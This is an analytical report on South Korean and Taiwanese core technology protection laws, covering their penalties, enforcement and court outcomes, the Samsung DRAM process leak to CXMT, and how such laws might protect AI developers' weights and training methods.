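# Core Technology Protection Laws in South Korea and Taiwan as Models for Protecting AI

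## What core technology laws add to ordinary trade secret law

South Korea and Taiwan each keep a government list of technologies they consider vital to the nation, and each punishes leaking them abroad more heavily than ordinary trade secret theft. South Korea does this under its Industrial Technology Protection Act of 2006 (in full, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology), and Taiwan under its National Security Act, which was amended for this purpose in May 2022. Such statutes can be called core technology laws. Their best-known cases concern computer chips, but AI companies also hold secrets that a rival state might want. For both industries, the question is whether a state can protect a company's secrets by declaring them a national asset.

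### The ordinary trade secret case

Companies in both countries already have some protection without any such declaration. A trade secret is information that is secret, has economic value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. Taiwan's *Trade Secrets Act* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2020) applies these three conditions to any method, process, formula, program, design or other information used in production, sales or operations. South Korea's ordinary statute, the *Unfair Competition Prevention and Trade Secret Protection Act* (2021), has nearly the same conditions. Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration and has no expiry date, but protection ends when the information becomes public.

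Suppose an engineer at a memory chip maker copies the recipe for one etching step (the gases, pressures and timings with which a machine cuts patterns into a silicon wafer) and joins a competitor. To win a trade secret claim, the employer must show that people in the trade did not already know the recipe, and the engineer's lawyers will search patents, conference papers and the machine supplier's manuals for it. The employer must also show that the recipe is worth money because competitors lack it, perhaps because it raises the share of working chips on each wafer. It must have taken reasonable measures to keep the recipe secret, such as passwords, access logs and confidentiality agreements. If the file sat on a drive open to the whole factory, the claim may fail even if no outsider ever saw it. Finally, the employer must prove wrongful conduct, such as unauthorised copying or breach of a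 duty of confidence. The engineer is free to use general skill and experience, so much of the argument is about whether what the engineer took was part of that skill or part of the recipe.

To secure a criminal conviction, Taiwanese prosecutors must also prove that the offender sought an illicit gain or meant to harm the holder of the secret. The basic offence carries up to five years in prison and can be prosecuted only if the victim complains. If the offender meant to use the secret abroad, including in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, the sentence is one to ten years and no complaint is needed.

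By 2021, critics in Taiwan thought this was too weak. An editorial in the Taipei Times (2021) put the conviction rate at only 10 percent and blamed judges for defining theft of trade secrets narrowly. Annual cases had risen from 92 in 2016 to 160 in 2020. The editorial also contrasted Taiwan's five-year maximum sentence with the ten-year maximum in the United States, which was a little unfair because Taiwan already allowed ten years for theft intended for use abroad. The conviction rate seems the more serious complaint, since a longer maximum sentence doesn't help a prosecutor who cannot prove the three conditions.

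### Four additional tools

A core technology law can add a government list of protected technologies, a requirement to get official approval before transferring them abroad, heavier criminal penalties, and restrictions on staff who know the technology. South Korea uses all four. Taiwan uses the list, the penalties and a travel restriction for some staff, but its National Security Act has no approval procedure for transfers.

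Under core technology laws, the government lists in advance which technologies matter to the nation. In South Korea, the industry minister designates a "national core technology" if its leak abroad could do significant harm to national security and the economy. The minister must also keep designations to the minimum necessary, according to the translation of the *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023) by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. A company can ask the ministry whether its technology is on the list. Taiwan's equivalent is the "national core key technology". The main test, according to Chambers' guide for foreign investors, *Investing In... 2026* (2026), is whether the technology would significantly damage national security, an industry's competitiveness or economic development if it reached foreign hands.

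South Korea and Taiwan differ in what a prosecutor must prove when a technology is on the list. The South Korean definition of a national core technology contains none of the three trade secret conditions, so the prosecutor can show that the technology is listed and then prove how the accused obtained, used or leaked it. In Taiwan, the prosecutor must prove both that the information was a trade secret and that it belonged to a listed technology. Liu Yi-chun, a Taiwanese prosecutor, objected to this double requirement at a conference reported by the Taipei Times (2023). She thought it would make convictions much harder and wanted Taiwan to copy the South Korean act. Prosecutors naturally prefer offences with fewer elements, and she was making a forecast two years before the first prosecutions under the amended law. But her reading of the statute is right, because Taiwan's list raises the penalty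 for stealing a trade secret without removing the difficulties of proof that the 2021 editorial complained about.

Transfer approval is the only one of these tools that restricts the technology's owner. Under ordinary law, a company may license its secrets to anyone. A South Korean company that developed a national core technology with government research money needs the minister's approval before it sells or transfers that technology to a foreign company. If it paid for the research itself, it must report the transfer in advance, and the minister can block it on grounds of national security. The same distinction applies to foreign takeovers and mergers. These rules address lawful sales in which the company profits but the country loses its lead, and they do little against theft. A company with a listed technology therefore gives up some control over its property in return for the extra protection.

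The South Korean act sets a minimum of three years in prison for anyone who takes or leaks a national core technology for use abroad. The court must also impose a fine, which the 2023 version of the act capped at 1.5 billion won. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025) reports that the cap rises to 6.5 billion won, or nearly US$5 million, on 22 July 2025. For Taiwan, Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act and the Act Governing Relations*, a law firm's summary of the 2022 changes, lists a maximum prison term of 12 years and a maximum fine of NT$100 million.

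The 12-year maximum applies to what lawyers in Taiwan call economic espionage, which means taking, using or leaking a listed trade secret for a foreign country, China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force. The official Chinese text, 全國法規資料庫's *國家安全法* (2022), sets three to ten years for someone who acts for none of these but intends to use the secret outside Taiwan. Ordinary trade secret law already allowed ten years, so the amendment raised only the minimum, from one year to three.

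Both countries can also fine the offender's employer unless it took proper care to prevent the crime. Both punish attempts, and South Korea also punishes preparation and conspiracy, which lets investigators step in before the files leave the country. Early action is important because punishment cannot restore the secrecy of copied technology. Ku Cheng-te, a High Court judge who spoke at the same 2023 conference as Liu, said that punishing offenders afterward has a limited effect and that prevention matters more.

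Limits on staff are meant to prevent leaks. In South Korea, the duty falls mainly on the employer, who must control access to a national core technology, manage the job changes of the specialists who handle it, and sign confidentiality agreements with them. Taiwan puts a duty on individuals, who need official approval before they travel to mainland China if they work on a core key technology with government funding above a set threshold, or did so in the past three years. This rule is in a separate statute on relations with the mainland and does not cover engineers on purely private projects.

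### Why both countries had chips in mind

Both lists cover more than chips. About a quarter of the 42 items on Taiwan's list at the end of November 2025 concerned semiconductors, according to *Taiwan's recent developments in trade secret protection*, an article by Chang, a patent lawyer. Chips still account for the most detected leaks from South Korea. The National Intelligence Service, the country's intelligence agency, detected 107 leaks of industrial technology abroad between 2021 and 2025, according to the Korea Herald's *Nearly 4 in 10 S. Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (2026). Forty concerned semiconductors, and displays came next with 21.

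Only nine of those 40 chip leaks involved a national core technology. The rest involved unlisted technology, for which South Korea's penalties are lighter. The figures include only leaks the agency detected, so they cannot show how much leaked in total or whether listing a technology deterred anyone.

South Korea and Taiwan each depend heavily on a few firms. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make most of the world's main type of memory chip, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest maker of chips designed by other companies. In September 2026, Samsung was on course for a quarterly operating profit above 100 trillion won (about US$74 billion), The Korea Herald reported. When a company earns that much, losing its technical lead hurts the whole country, not just its shareholders.

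Much of that lead consists of process knowledge. A competitor can buy many of the same machines from the same suppliers, but not the settings that the leading firms found through years of expensive trial and error across hundreds of production steps. Someone who obtains those settings skips the failed experiments. The South Korean government has begun to count development costs as part of the harm. On 19 October 2026, it announced tougher consequences for leaks that would include compensation for the victim's development costs, according to *칼 빼든 정부, 산업부에 특사경 도입… “기술유출하면 개발비까지 배상”* (안, 2026).

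Engineers also take process knowledge with them when they change jobs, and Chinese chip makers have been hiring them. Taipei Times' *NSTC lists 22 technologies key to security*, a report on Taiwan's first list, describes years of poaching and theft by Chinese competitors under pressure from Beijing to make China self-sufficient in chips. Po-Chien Chen, a lawyer who appears in Jones Day's *Taiwan's Enhanced Trade Secret Restrictions and Stricter Penalties*, likewise traces the 2022 amendment to Chinese competitors that attracted Taiwanese engineers. He expected American sanctions on Chinese companies to bring more such cases. Ordinary trade secret law has the most trouble with these hires, because hiring an engineer is usually legal and the new employer may learn the process without anyone copying a file.

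### Who runs the system

In South Korea the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (until recently the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy) administers the act. Its minister chairs the Industrial Technology Protection Committee, which considers designations and export approvals and includes an intelligence official. The National Intelligence Service detects many leaks and refers them to investigators. A company that suspects a leak of national core technology must report it at once to the ministry and the intelligence service, even if doing so is embarrassing. Criminal cases go through the ordinary district courts, high courts and Supreme Court.

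The middle of this chain changed on 2 October 2026, when the government replaced the Prosecutors' Office, which could investigate leaks itself, with a Prosecution Service that decides on indictments and argues cases in court but may not investigate (Jung, *Korea abolishes Prosecutors' Office after 78 years*, 2026). The new service can ask the police to do more work on a weak case but cannot compel them. The police and a new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency now handle investigations. The agency's Suwon office has a division for defence industry and industrial technology crimes, according to Prokerala's *South Korea's Serious Crimes Investigation Agency to launch in October* (2026). The agency opened short of staff, and would still have lacked about 900 people if it had hired everyone who applied.

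Park Sung-hyun, a prosecutor in the Seoul unit for technology crimes, expected a large gap in leak investigations as a result. He said so in 홍's *기술 유출은 국익과 직결… 檢 개혁, 이념에 매몰돼선 안 돼* (2026), days before he and his colleagues lost their investigative powers, so he had a stake in the matter. Other bodies have taken on such cases. The Ministry of Intellectual Property has its own technology police. According to 이데일리's *반도체 검사 핵심기술, 해외 빼돌린 임직원들 검거* (2026), they had made arrests over chip inspection technology by mid-October, in the first of their overseas leak cases that the new Prosecution Service indicted. The government also plans to give the industry ministry its own investigators, which would leave at least four bodies with a claim on the same kind of case.

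Taiwan's arrangement is simpler. The National Science and Technology Council, the government's science ministry, draws up the list, and the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, announces it. The Ministry of Justice's Investigation Bureau and the prosecutors build the cases. Trials begin in the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, whose judges work with in-house technical experts. Chang notes that cases about core key technologies skip the usual first level and start in the court's appellate division. That removes one round of appeal, which saves time in an industry where a secret may lose its value within a few years.

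### What an AI developer has to protect

The most valuable single item is usually a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief with the file needs only enough computing power to run the model, and doesn't have to repeat the training. This makes weights more exposed than a chip recipe, which is useless without a factory and people who can run it.

Training methods are closer to a chip maker's process knowledge. They include the model's design, the order and mixture of its training material, and the many small choices that researchers settled through expensive experiments. A researcher who changes jobs can carry much of this knowledge in memory. Developers also guard their data, especially material they bought, cleaned or paid experts to write, and their unreleased plans, such as a coming model's abilities or the next year's research direction.

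South Korean police already watch for leaks of AI technology. In August 2026 they announced 79 additional staff to work on technology leaks in chips, AI, batteries and defence, according to 조 (2026), *기술유출 범죄 45%↑...경찰, 전담 대응인력 79명 확충*.

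## South Korea's designation system and its early cases, 2006–2022

South Korea enacted the Industrial Technology Protection Act on 27 October 2006. Trade secret theft had been a crime there since 1991, but prosecutors had won few convictions and the courts had suspended most of the prison sentences. *営業秘密の刑事的保護* (Mun 2016), a law journal article on the act's criminal provisions, lists this among the reasons for a second statute. The older law also protected only the secrets of private companies, which left out universities and research institutes at a time when the state was funding more of their work. Foreign buyers had also often obtained technology from financially troubled South Korean companies through deals that looked lawful. Some academics and labour groups strongly opposed the act. Critics had long objected that such laws limit people's freedom to choose their work.

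### How a technology gets onto the list

The act covers "industrial technology" and a narrower class within it, national core technologies. Article 2(1) defines industrial technology as technology that a government agency has designated, announced or certified under this act or one of several others, such as those on construction, health and the environment. According to CSET's translation of the January 2023 version, Article 2(2) requires that leaking a national core technology abroad would risk serious harm. The technology must also either have high technical and economic value in markets at home and abroad or belong to an industry with high growth potential. The growth criterion allows a technology to qualify before anyone has made much money from it.

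Under Article 9, the industry minister or the head of another ministry can propose a technology for designation. They must weigh its effect on security and the economy, the market share of the products that use it, the state of research, and the benefits of letting it spread. The Industrial Technology Protection Committee then reviews the proposal. Article 7 limits the committee to 25 members, including vice-ministers and outside experts chosen by the industry minister, who chairs it. After the review, the industry minister makes the designation and announces it, so the same person can propose a technology, chair the review and make the decision. A company that holds the technology can ask for a hearing, but the act does not require its consent. The minister can change or cancel a designation by the same procedure.

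The list had 47 entries in September 2015, by Mun's count. By early 2024 it had 71, including 11 on semiconductors, according to Asia Economy's *National Core Technologies Leaked in 49 Cases*. One semiconductor entry covers the design, process and device technology for sub-30-nanometre DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

Entries this broad leave room for argument about which files they cover. A company can ask the ministry for a ruling under Article 9(6), but Hwang and Kwon's (2022) study of acquittals, *Discussion On the Status and Improvements For Technology Leakage Crimes*, found that courts treat that ruling as an opinion and decide the question again. In one case from the study, a Chinese ship inspector had copied files about a drillship, a vessel that drills for oil at sea, from a South Korean shipyard. The government's list of advanced products included drillships, and its list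 of national core technologies included the design of high-value ships. The court held that only the design files counted as industrial technology and acquitted the inspector of leaking industrial technology through the other files. Prosecutors under this act don't have to prove the three trade secret conditions, but they may still have to argue over whether each file fits the wording of the list.

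### What the holder must do

Article 10 requires employers to control access and manage staff, and it also mentions protected zones and bag searches at the door. Employees may not obstruct these measures without good reason. The act is much more lenient toward employers. In the January 2023 version, a company that failed to take the measures faced no fine for it, and the minister could only recommend improvements under Article 13. A company that hid a leak from the authorities risked a fine of at most 10 million won, then about US$7,700. That is a trivial sum for a large chip maker, and the embarrassment of reporting a leak could easily cost it more.

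Article 11 governs exports, and the grounds for refusal depend on who paid for the research. Exporting state-funded technology requires approval, and the decision takes into account both national security and the economy. Exporting self-funded technology requires only notice, and the minister can stop it only after finding that the export would probably have a material impact on national security. A company that paid for its own research therefore has a better chance of exporting technology whose loss would hurt only the economy.

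If a company exports without approval or notice, or lies to get approval, the minister can have the intelligence service investigate and can then order the company to stop the export and undo it. Mun doubted that such an order would achieve much, because the foreign company would still have the knowledge it had gained.

A foreign company could also obtain the technology by buying its owner. The legislature added Article 11-2 in 2011 to address this, and extended it to self-funded technology in August 2019. The minister may attach conditions to an approval. Any holder must also promptly report any foreign takeover attempt it discovers, including uninvited bids. The minister can order the company to undo a deal that threatens national security.

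### LG Display's television panels

In July 2017, the screen maker LG Display applied for approval to produce large organic light-emitting diode (OLED) television panels in Guangzhou, China. The panel technology was presumably already on the list, since the company needed approval. The plant would cost about 5 trillion won (US$4.65 billion) and be the first OLED plant built abroad by a South Korean company, according to ETNews' *LG Display Receives Conditional Approval for Its Investment on OLED plant* (2017).

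The ministry was supposed to decide within 45 days, not counting the technical review, and no earlier application had taken more than 90 days in all. This one took five months. On 18 September, the industry minister told large companies to reconsider investing in China. The next day the ministry set up a special subcommittee, which met three times in September and October. A committee of display experts met on 30 November, and the full Industrial Technology Protection Committee approved the plan on 26 December at its first in-person meeting. Until then, it had only collected its members' opinions on the experts' reviews. ETNews blamed the delay on a dispute between South Korea and China and on worries about leaks.

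The approval came with three conditions. LG Display had to guard the plant closely, and it agreed to security checks every six months. It had to use a certain share of South Korean equipment and materials, which ETNews estimated at around 70 percent. It also had to keep developing the next generation of panels in South Korea. The ministry justified the approval by citing the larger market and the jobs it would create at LG Display's suppliers, according to The Nation's *LG Display’s OLED plant in China approved by government*.

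Only the security condition dealt directly with leaks. With the other two, the government used its veto for industrial policy, to keep orders and research in the country. Those two conditions probably put little burden on LG Display, because it already bought most of its main equipment from South Korean firms and planned to keep its most advanced line at Paju, South Korea. The delay was a more obvious burden, since the company had hoped to start investing in September. The Guangzhou plant began mass-production shipments in July 2020, Asia Economy reported.

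### Offences and penalties in January 2023

The offences in Article 14 include stealing industrial technology, leaking it in breach of a duty of confidence, and acquiring or using it while knowing that someone else stole or leaked it. They also include keeping files after the owner has asked for them back, exporting a national core technology without the required approval, and ignoring an order from the minister. Articles 36 and 37 set the penalties.

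| Offence | Article | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing, leaking or knowingly receiving national core technology for use abroad | 36(1) | At least 3 years | And up to 1.5 billion won |
| Other offences involving industrial technology for use abroad | 36(2) | Up to 15 years | Or up to 1.5 billion won |
| Most of the same offences without the aim of use abroad | 36(3) | Up to 10 years | Or up to 1 billion won |
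| Receiving leaked technology through gross negligence | 36(4) | Up to 3 years | Or up to 300 million won |
| Preparing or conspiring to commit an offence for use abroad | 37(1) | Up to 3 years | Or up to 30 million won |

An owner who exports its own national core technology without approval faces up to 15 years in prison, but the three-year minimum does not apply, and a court may impose only a fine.

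These penalties had risen in steps. When Mun wrote, the maximum sentence was ten years for a leak abroad and five for a domestic leak. An amendment in March 2016 raised these to 15 and seven years. The amendment of August 2019 raised the domestic maximum to ten years and created the separate offence for national core technology, with its three-year minimum. It also let courts award up to three times the actual damage for deliberate violations. Before that, the act had no rule on damages, although since 2011 a company could ask a court to stop a violation.

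The amendment of 3 January 2023, the last one in the official list kept by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2024) before the changes of 2024, changed what prosecutors had to prove about the state of mind of the accused. Until then, an employee who leaked technology in breach of a duty of confidence was guilty only if the purpose was to make an improper gain or harm the owner. Under the new wording, it was enough to know that such a gain or harm would result. The legislature made a similar change for foreign takeovers without approval. The committee that drafted the bill gave leaks of semiconductor and AI technology as the reason, according to JETRO's *韓国知的財産ニュース 2022年12月前期* (2022), a newsletter from Japan's trade promotion agency. (CSET's translation still prints the old wording in these places.)

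The amendment kept another purpose requirement. To obtain the heavier penalties in Article 36(1) and (2), prosecutors still had to prove that the accused intended the technology to be used in a foreign country.

### How many leaks the authorities found

The National Intelligence Service counted 99 leaks of industrial technology abroad from 2017 to February 2022, and 34 of them involved national core technologies. Displays had the most cases with 19, followed by semiconductors and electronics with 17 each, cars with nine, and shipbuilding, telecommunications and machinery with eight each. Among the national core technologies, shipbuilding had the most cases with seven, and semiconductors had six, according to Kim's *Semiconductors, Core to Technology Security... Mountains of Challenges in Intellectual Property Protection*.

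It isn't clear that all 99 were leaks. Kim describes them as technologies that went abroad, while Hwang and Kwon call them attempts that the agency caught. According to Hwang and Kwon, the agency estimated the damage at 22 trillion won by assuming that the national core technologies had actually got out, so the figure is a guess at what the country might have lost.

The industry ministry later gave Hong Seok-jun, a member of parliament, figures showing 165 leaks abroad from 2016 to 2023, 49 of them involving national core technologies. Semiconductors now led with 39 cases, ahead of electronics with 32 and displays with 25. Detected chip leaks rose from one in 2016 to three in 2019 and 13 in 2023.

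Yet the number of leaks that the authorities detect depends on how hard they look as well as on how many occur. If 50 leaks happen every year, investigators might catch five. If the government then doubles the number of investigators and they catch ten, recorded leaks double even though the actual number is still 50. Undetected leaks are also unlikely to resemble detected ones. An engineer who downloads 500 files before resigning leaves a record on the company's server, but one who remembers the important settings does not.

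The same problem affects the figures for national core technologies. Hwang and Kwon note that cases involving these technologies rose from three in 2017 to ten in 2021, and infer that the law was not deterring enough people. But the total for all industrial technology was 24 in 2017 and 22 in 2021. The counts don't show whether leaks shifted towards the most valuable technology, the agency concentrated on it, or a longer list of national core technologies made more cases count as such.

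Official counts of technology leaks sometimes differ. The intelligence service reported 93 leaks from 2018 to 2022, according to Asia Economy's *KIPO "Strengthening Prevention of Technology Theft... Improving Lenient Punishments"*. Park's *Among South Korea's National Core Technologies, Semiconductors Are the Most Leaked Overseas* reports that Song Ki-heon, a member of parliament, announced 109 cases for a period four months shorter, based on data from intelligence agencies and the ministry. The two totals may count different things. In Song's figures, large companies owned the technology in 22 of 36 national core technology cases, while small and medium-sized firms owned it in 65 of the 109 industrial technology cases.

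### What happened in court

On 28 August 2023, the industry ministry said that 30.3 percent of court rulings in leak cases were acquittals and 54.5 percent were suspended sentences, which keep offenders out of prison unless they reoffend. Neither Asia Economy's *Most Technology Leaks Result in Suspended Sentences* nor Taipei Times gave the period covered or the number of cases. The smallest number of cases that produces both percentages is 33, with 10 acquittals and 18 suspended sentences. If the ministry counted only 33 cases, each one changed the result by about three percentage points.

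Other counts do give their period and number of cases. Hwang and Kwon's count combines cases under the Industrial Technology Protection Act with those under the ordinary trade secret statute. The others cover only cases under the Act, and all of them concern first-instance trials.

| Period | Source | Cases | Acquitted | Suspended sentence | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020, both laws | Hwang and Kwon | 835 | 22.9% | 36.1% | 9.9% |
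| 2017–2021 | Park | 81 | 34.6% | 39.5% | 6.2% |
| 2016–2023 | Asia Economy | 114 | 29.8% | 35.1% | 10.5% |

The ministry's acquittal rate is consistent with these figures. Its rate of suspended sentences looks too high, unless it comes from an unusual period. In every set of figures, about a tenth of cases or fewer ended in prison. Acquittals were much rarer among all criminal defendants in South Korea, at 3.0 percent from 2017 to 2021, according to Park's *Industrial Technology Crime Acquittal Rate at 35%*.

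The acquittal rate varied widely from year to year, however. In 2021, courts acquitted in 20 of 33 cases, according to Asia Economy's *"Strengthen Punishment Standards for Technology Leakage," FKI Submits Opinion to Supreme Court*. If Park's figures come from the same court records, 20 of the 28 acquittals in her five-year period came in 2021, and the rate for the other four years was about 17 percent. That is still far above normal, but half the rate that business groups were quoting.

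### Why proving intent was hard

The ministry blamed the acquittals on the need to prove the defendant's purpose. The Supreme Court held, in a ruling described by the law firm Shin & Kim, that leaking technology while knowing it is protected does not establish a purpose. Judges must infer the purpose from circumstances such as the person's job and motives, how they took the information, and the relationship between the owner and the recipient.

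In one case in Hwang and Kwon's study, an engineer at an equipment supplier put part of a customer's national core technology on a card-shaped USB drive, carried it out without permission and passed it to colleagues at the supplier's head office in Israel. The engineer had knowingly broken the customer's security rules, but the court acquitted because the engineer seemed to be trying to fix and improve the equipment, which would have benefited the customer, and there was not enough evidence that the data had reached a competitor.

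The court also acquitted the defendant in the other case, a senior executive who had taken home a large amount of material, including national core technology, and had been in touch with a recruiter. Prosecutors took this as preparation for a move to a competitor. But the executive had been printing documents, studying them at home and throwing them away for about seven years, and there was no evidence of concrete talks about a new job.

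The executive's case also shows why a defence lawyer would want to keep the purpose requirement. Many employees break security rules to get their work done, often with their managers' tacit approval. Without the requirement, an engineer who emails a file to a foreign colleague to solve a problem could commit the same crime as one who sells it, and since 2019 that crime has carried at least three years in prison. Mun's objections to the act's breadth add to this concern. The act's duty of confidence can arise from an unwritten understanding, so it may bind temporary workers and subcontractors' staff, and its definitions refer to so many other laws that an ordinary person may not know what they cover.

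Hwang and Kwon would rather punish any unauthorised use or removal of the information and let judges consider an innocent work purpose at sentencing. That seems to offer little protection to an engineer with such a purpose, who would still have a criminal record. They asked 75 lawyers, investigators and security managers to rate five remedies for wrongful acquittals. Legal changes such as dropping the purpose requirement ranked last, although every remedy scored above four out of five.

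The need to prove an improper purpose also probably does not explain most of the acquittals. Hwang and Kwon cite a patent office study of 341 grounds for acquittal under the ordinary trade secret statute between 2017 and 2019. Only 16 were failures to prove an improper purpose, while in 169 the owner had not guarded the information well enough. Purpose presumably matters more under the Industrial Technology Protection Act, where prosecutors do not have to prove the trade secret conditions, but the ministry published no similar breakdown for that act.

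Part of the trouble was that the defence understood the technology better than the prosecution. For example, a company might patent a process for any setting between 1 and 10 but keep secret that 3.6 works best. The defence then produces the patent and argues that the process is public. A prosecutor who has dozens of other cases and moves to a new post within a year may not know how to answer. The company's engineers do know, but they had no clear right to take part in the trial except as witnesses.

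The suspended sentences resulted instead from judges using the sentencing guidelines for ordinary trade secret theft in cases of leaks abroad. These guidelines recommended one to three and a half years in a standard case and at most six years in an aggravated one. Most defendants were also first offenders, which counted in their favour. Those who went to prison often served short terms. In July 2022, a Seoul court gave 18 months to the head of a supplier who had stolen technology from Semes, a Samsung subsidiary, to develop equipment for export to China, according to Moon's *After Semiconductor Technology Leakage... The 'Lenient' Industrial Technology Protection Act Under Fire*.

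In August 2023, the ministry described the two problems as a cycle in which acquittals left too few convictions to justify tougher guidelines. It asked for higher sentencing ranges and another amendment to replace the purpose requirement with a knowledge requirement. Shin & Kim had already warned that the January amendment would lead to more disputes over job changes and subcontracting.

Any such change takes years to reach the courts, because judges generally apply the version of the law in force when the accused acted. In May 2025, the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) was still deciding a case under the version from before March 2016.

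## The leak of Samsung's memory chip process to CXMT, 2016–2026

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's biggest maker of DRAM memory chips. South Korean prosecutors say that it started in 2016 with a stolen Samsung process, a national core technology. The case is the best available test of whether criminal punishment comes in time to protect a secret, and here it came too late. The first conviction came in February 2025, more than eight years after the leak, by which time CXMT was already mass-producing chips of the same generation.

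### A recipe of about 600 steps

DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor beside it lets the charge in or out. The 18-nanometre figure is roughly the width of the narrowest lines in the grid of memory cells. Narrower lines let a manufacturer fit more cells on each wafer, so each chip costs less. But a narrower capacitor holds less charge, so the manufacturer has to build it taller and coat it with films only a few atoms thick. A small error in one step can ruin every chip on the wafer.

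Engineers record the whole sequence in a process recipe plan. According to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026), Samsung's plan has about 600 steps, gives the temperatures and equipment pressures, and took five years to work out. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (over US$1 billion) on the process and in 2016 became the first company to develop it. The spending figure comes from 채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, which retells reports by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo.

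### How the recipe reached CXMT

CXMT began in 2016 with money from local governments and chip design firms, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*. It hired from Samsung almost at once, offering at least twice the old salary after tax. Two of its first South Korean recruits were Kim, a former department head who ran its first DRAM development team, and Jeon, who had spent 28 years at Samsung and worked out what it cost to equip a factory. (South Korean reports give only the defendants' surnames.)

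In August 2016 Kim and Jeon presented an investment plan to CXMT's executives called Project Hefei, after the company's home city. Prosecutors say the plan was to obtain Samsung's recipe by September, hire key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month from August 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap* describes the leaked court documents that contain this timetable, though its headline attributes the prosecution's account to the court. If the document is genuine, CXMT set out to get the recipe rather than simply hiring engineers who happened to bring it.

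According to Jeon, CXMT's own first recipe was poor. In September 2016, Park, a Samsung engineer who had worked on the 18-nanometre process, copied information about it by hand onto 12 notebook pages and left for CXMT. CXMT then quickly completed a recipe of 615 steps, and their order hardly changed afterwards. Prosecutors told the appeal court that the recipe had grown from 536 steps to 615 after CXMT hired a specialist in ion implantation, which shoots charged atoms into the silicon. *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) does not name the specialist, who was probably Park.

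If the notebook covered every step, Park fitted about 50 steps on a page. That leaves room for the order, the machine and perhaps a few settings, but hardly for everything a factory needs. A download log would also not record notes written in a notebook.

The people involved seem to have known the risk. CXMT executives used the code name "Yellow Mountain" for Samsung, and some South Koreans joined through a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up. Jeon admitted in court that CXMT staff had instructions to assume that Samsung and the National Intelligence Service were always nearby. Anyone arrested or barred from leaving a country was to send four hearts on WeChat.

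### How investigators found out

Kim went back to South Korea in 2021 and started a second venture. Biz Hankook's *State secrets stacked away on a server bound for China*, a partly dramatised reconstruction with changed names, describes a project at a new Shanghai company to build deposition furnaces, the machines that lay down those thin films. CXMT was the intended customer. In May 2022 two engineers at Eugene Technology, a South Korean equipment maker, printed 1,120 pages of drawings and drove off with them. That September Kim set up a storage server at his home that the Shanghai team could access over the internet, so nobody had to carry papers through an airport. He also put his old Samsung material on it.

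The National Intelligence Service found signs of the leak in the spring of 2023. In May it asked prosecutors to investigate, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China'*. An insider at the Shanghai company handed over the server's data, which included a presentation with photographs of Samsung's recipe. 채 instead says that the server was seized and that the investigation started in 2022. But the furnace theft happened in 2022, and the other two accounts agree that the investigation started in 2023.

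The authorities found the 2016 leak because Kim, one of the participants, joined another theft six years later and had kept his photographs. After Kim's arrest, Park reportedly complained to Jeon that he had told Kim not to take photographs. Park, who had copied the recipe, then disappeared and so has not stood trial. He is believed to be in China, and Interpol has issued a red notice for him.

### Kim's sentence and the Supreme Court

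Prosecutors indicted Kim and his accomplices in 2024. In February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won (about US$139,000), as reported in DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*. Bang, a former Eugene Technology employee, received two and a half years. On 23 July 2025 the Seoul High Court cut Kim's prison term to six years because he had cooperated with prosecutors, according to Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025).

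Both courts had acquitted the defendants on some charges because they held that uploading the secrets to Kim's server counted as "using" them, and that passing them between accomplices was only a means to that use. On 15 January 2026 the Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back. Under its ruling, if one engineer uploads drawings and another who has never seen them opens them, the first has disclosed a trade secret and the second has acquired one, even if they had agreed to use the drawings together.

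Yoon & Yang's *Korean Supreme Court Recognizes Separate Offenses of “Disclosure” and “Acquisition”* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning, which started from the ordinary trade secret statute. That statute lists acquiring, using and disclosing a secret as separate crimes, and the legislature had kept widening the list to protect companies better. Use also doesn't require a prior disclosure, since an employee who already knows a secret can use it.

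The judges also found that the lower courts' view would have an odd result. Conspirators caught just as they began to use a secret would be guilty only of an attempt, for which a judge may reduce the sentence, while people who swapped the secret with no plan to use it would be guilty of a completed crime. The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning that day to engineers who had pooled secrets about camera inspection equipment before moving to a Chinese company, according to its summary (대법원, 2026).

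At the retrial, prosecutors asked for a 20-year prison sentence for Kim. His lawyer answered that Kim had worked only in production plants and that CXMT had shut him out of development and finally dismissed him, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Seek 20-Year Prison Term for Former Samsung Manager*. This account is hard to reconcile with Kim's post as head of development. On 23 April 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced him to six years and four months, with the same fine, and added three months to Bang's term.

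The Supreme Court's broader reading therefore added four months to Kim's sentence, which was still shorter than the one he received at his first trial. Part of the reason may be that the upload counts as a single act, even though it broke both the trade secret statute and the Industrial Technology Protection Act. Financial News' *Is Stealing Technology the End of It?* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court treated it this way, and South Korean courts punish such an act only under the heavier provision. The ruling may matter more in cases where investigators intervene before anyone has used the secret.

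### Jeon and the other defendants of 2025

During 2025 prosecutors indicted ten more people, including Jeon and the head of CXMT's second development team. They charged the team head and two colleagues on 1 October, and accuse the three of taking 1.5 to 3 billion won each over four to six years, at three to five times their Samsung salaries.

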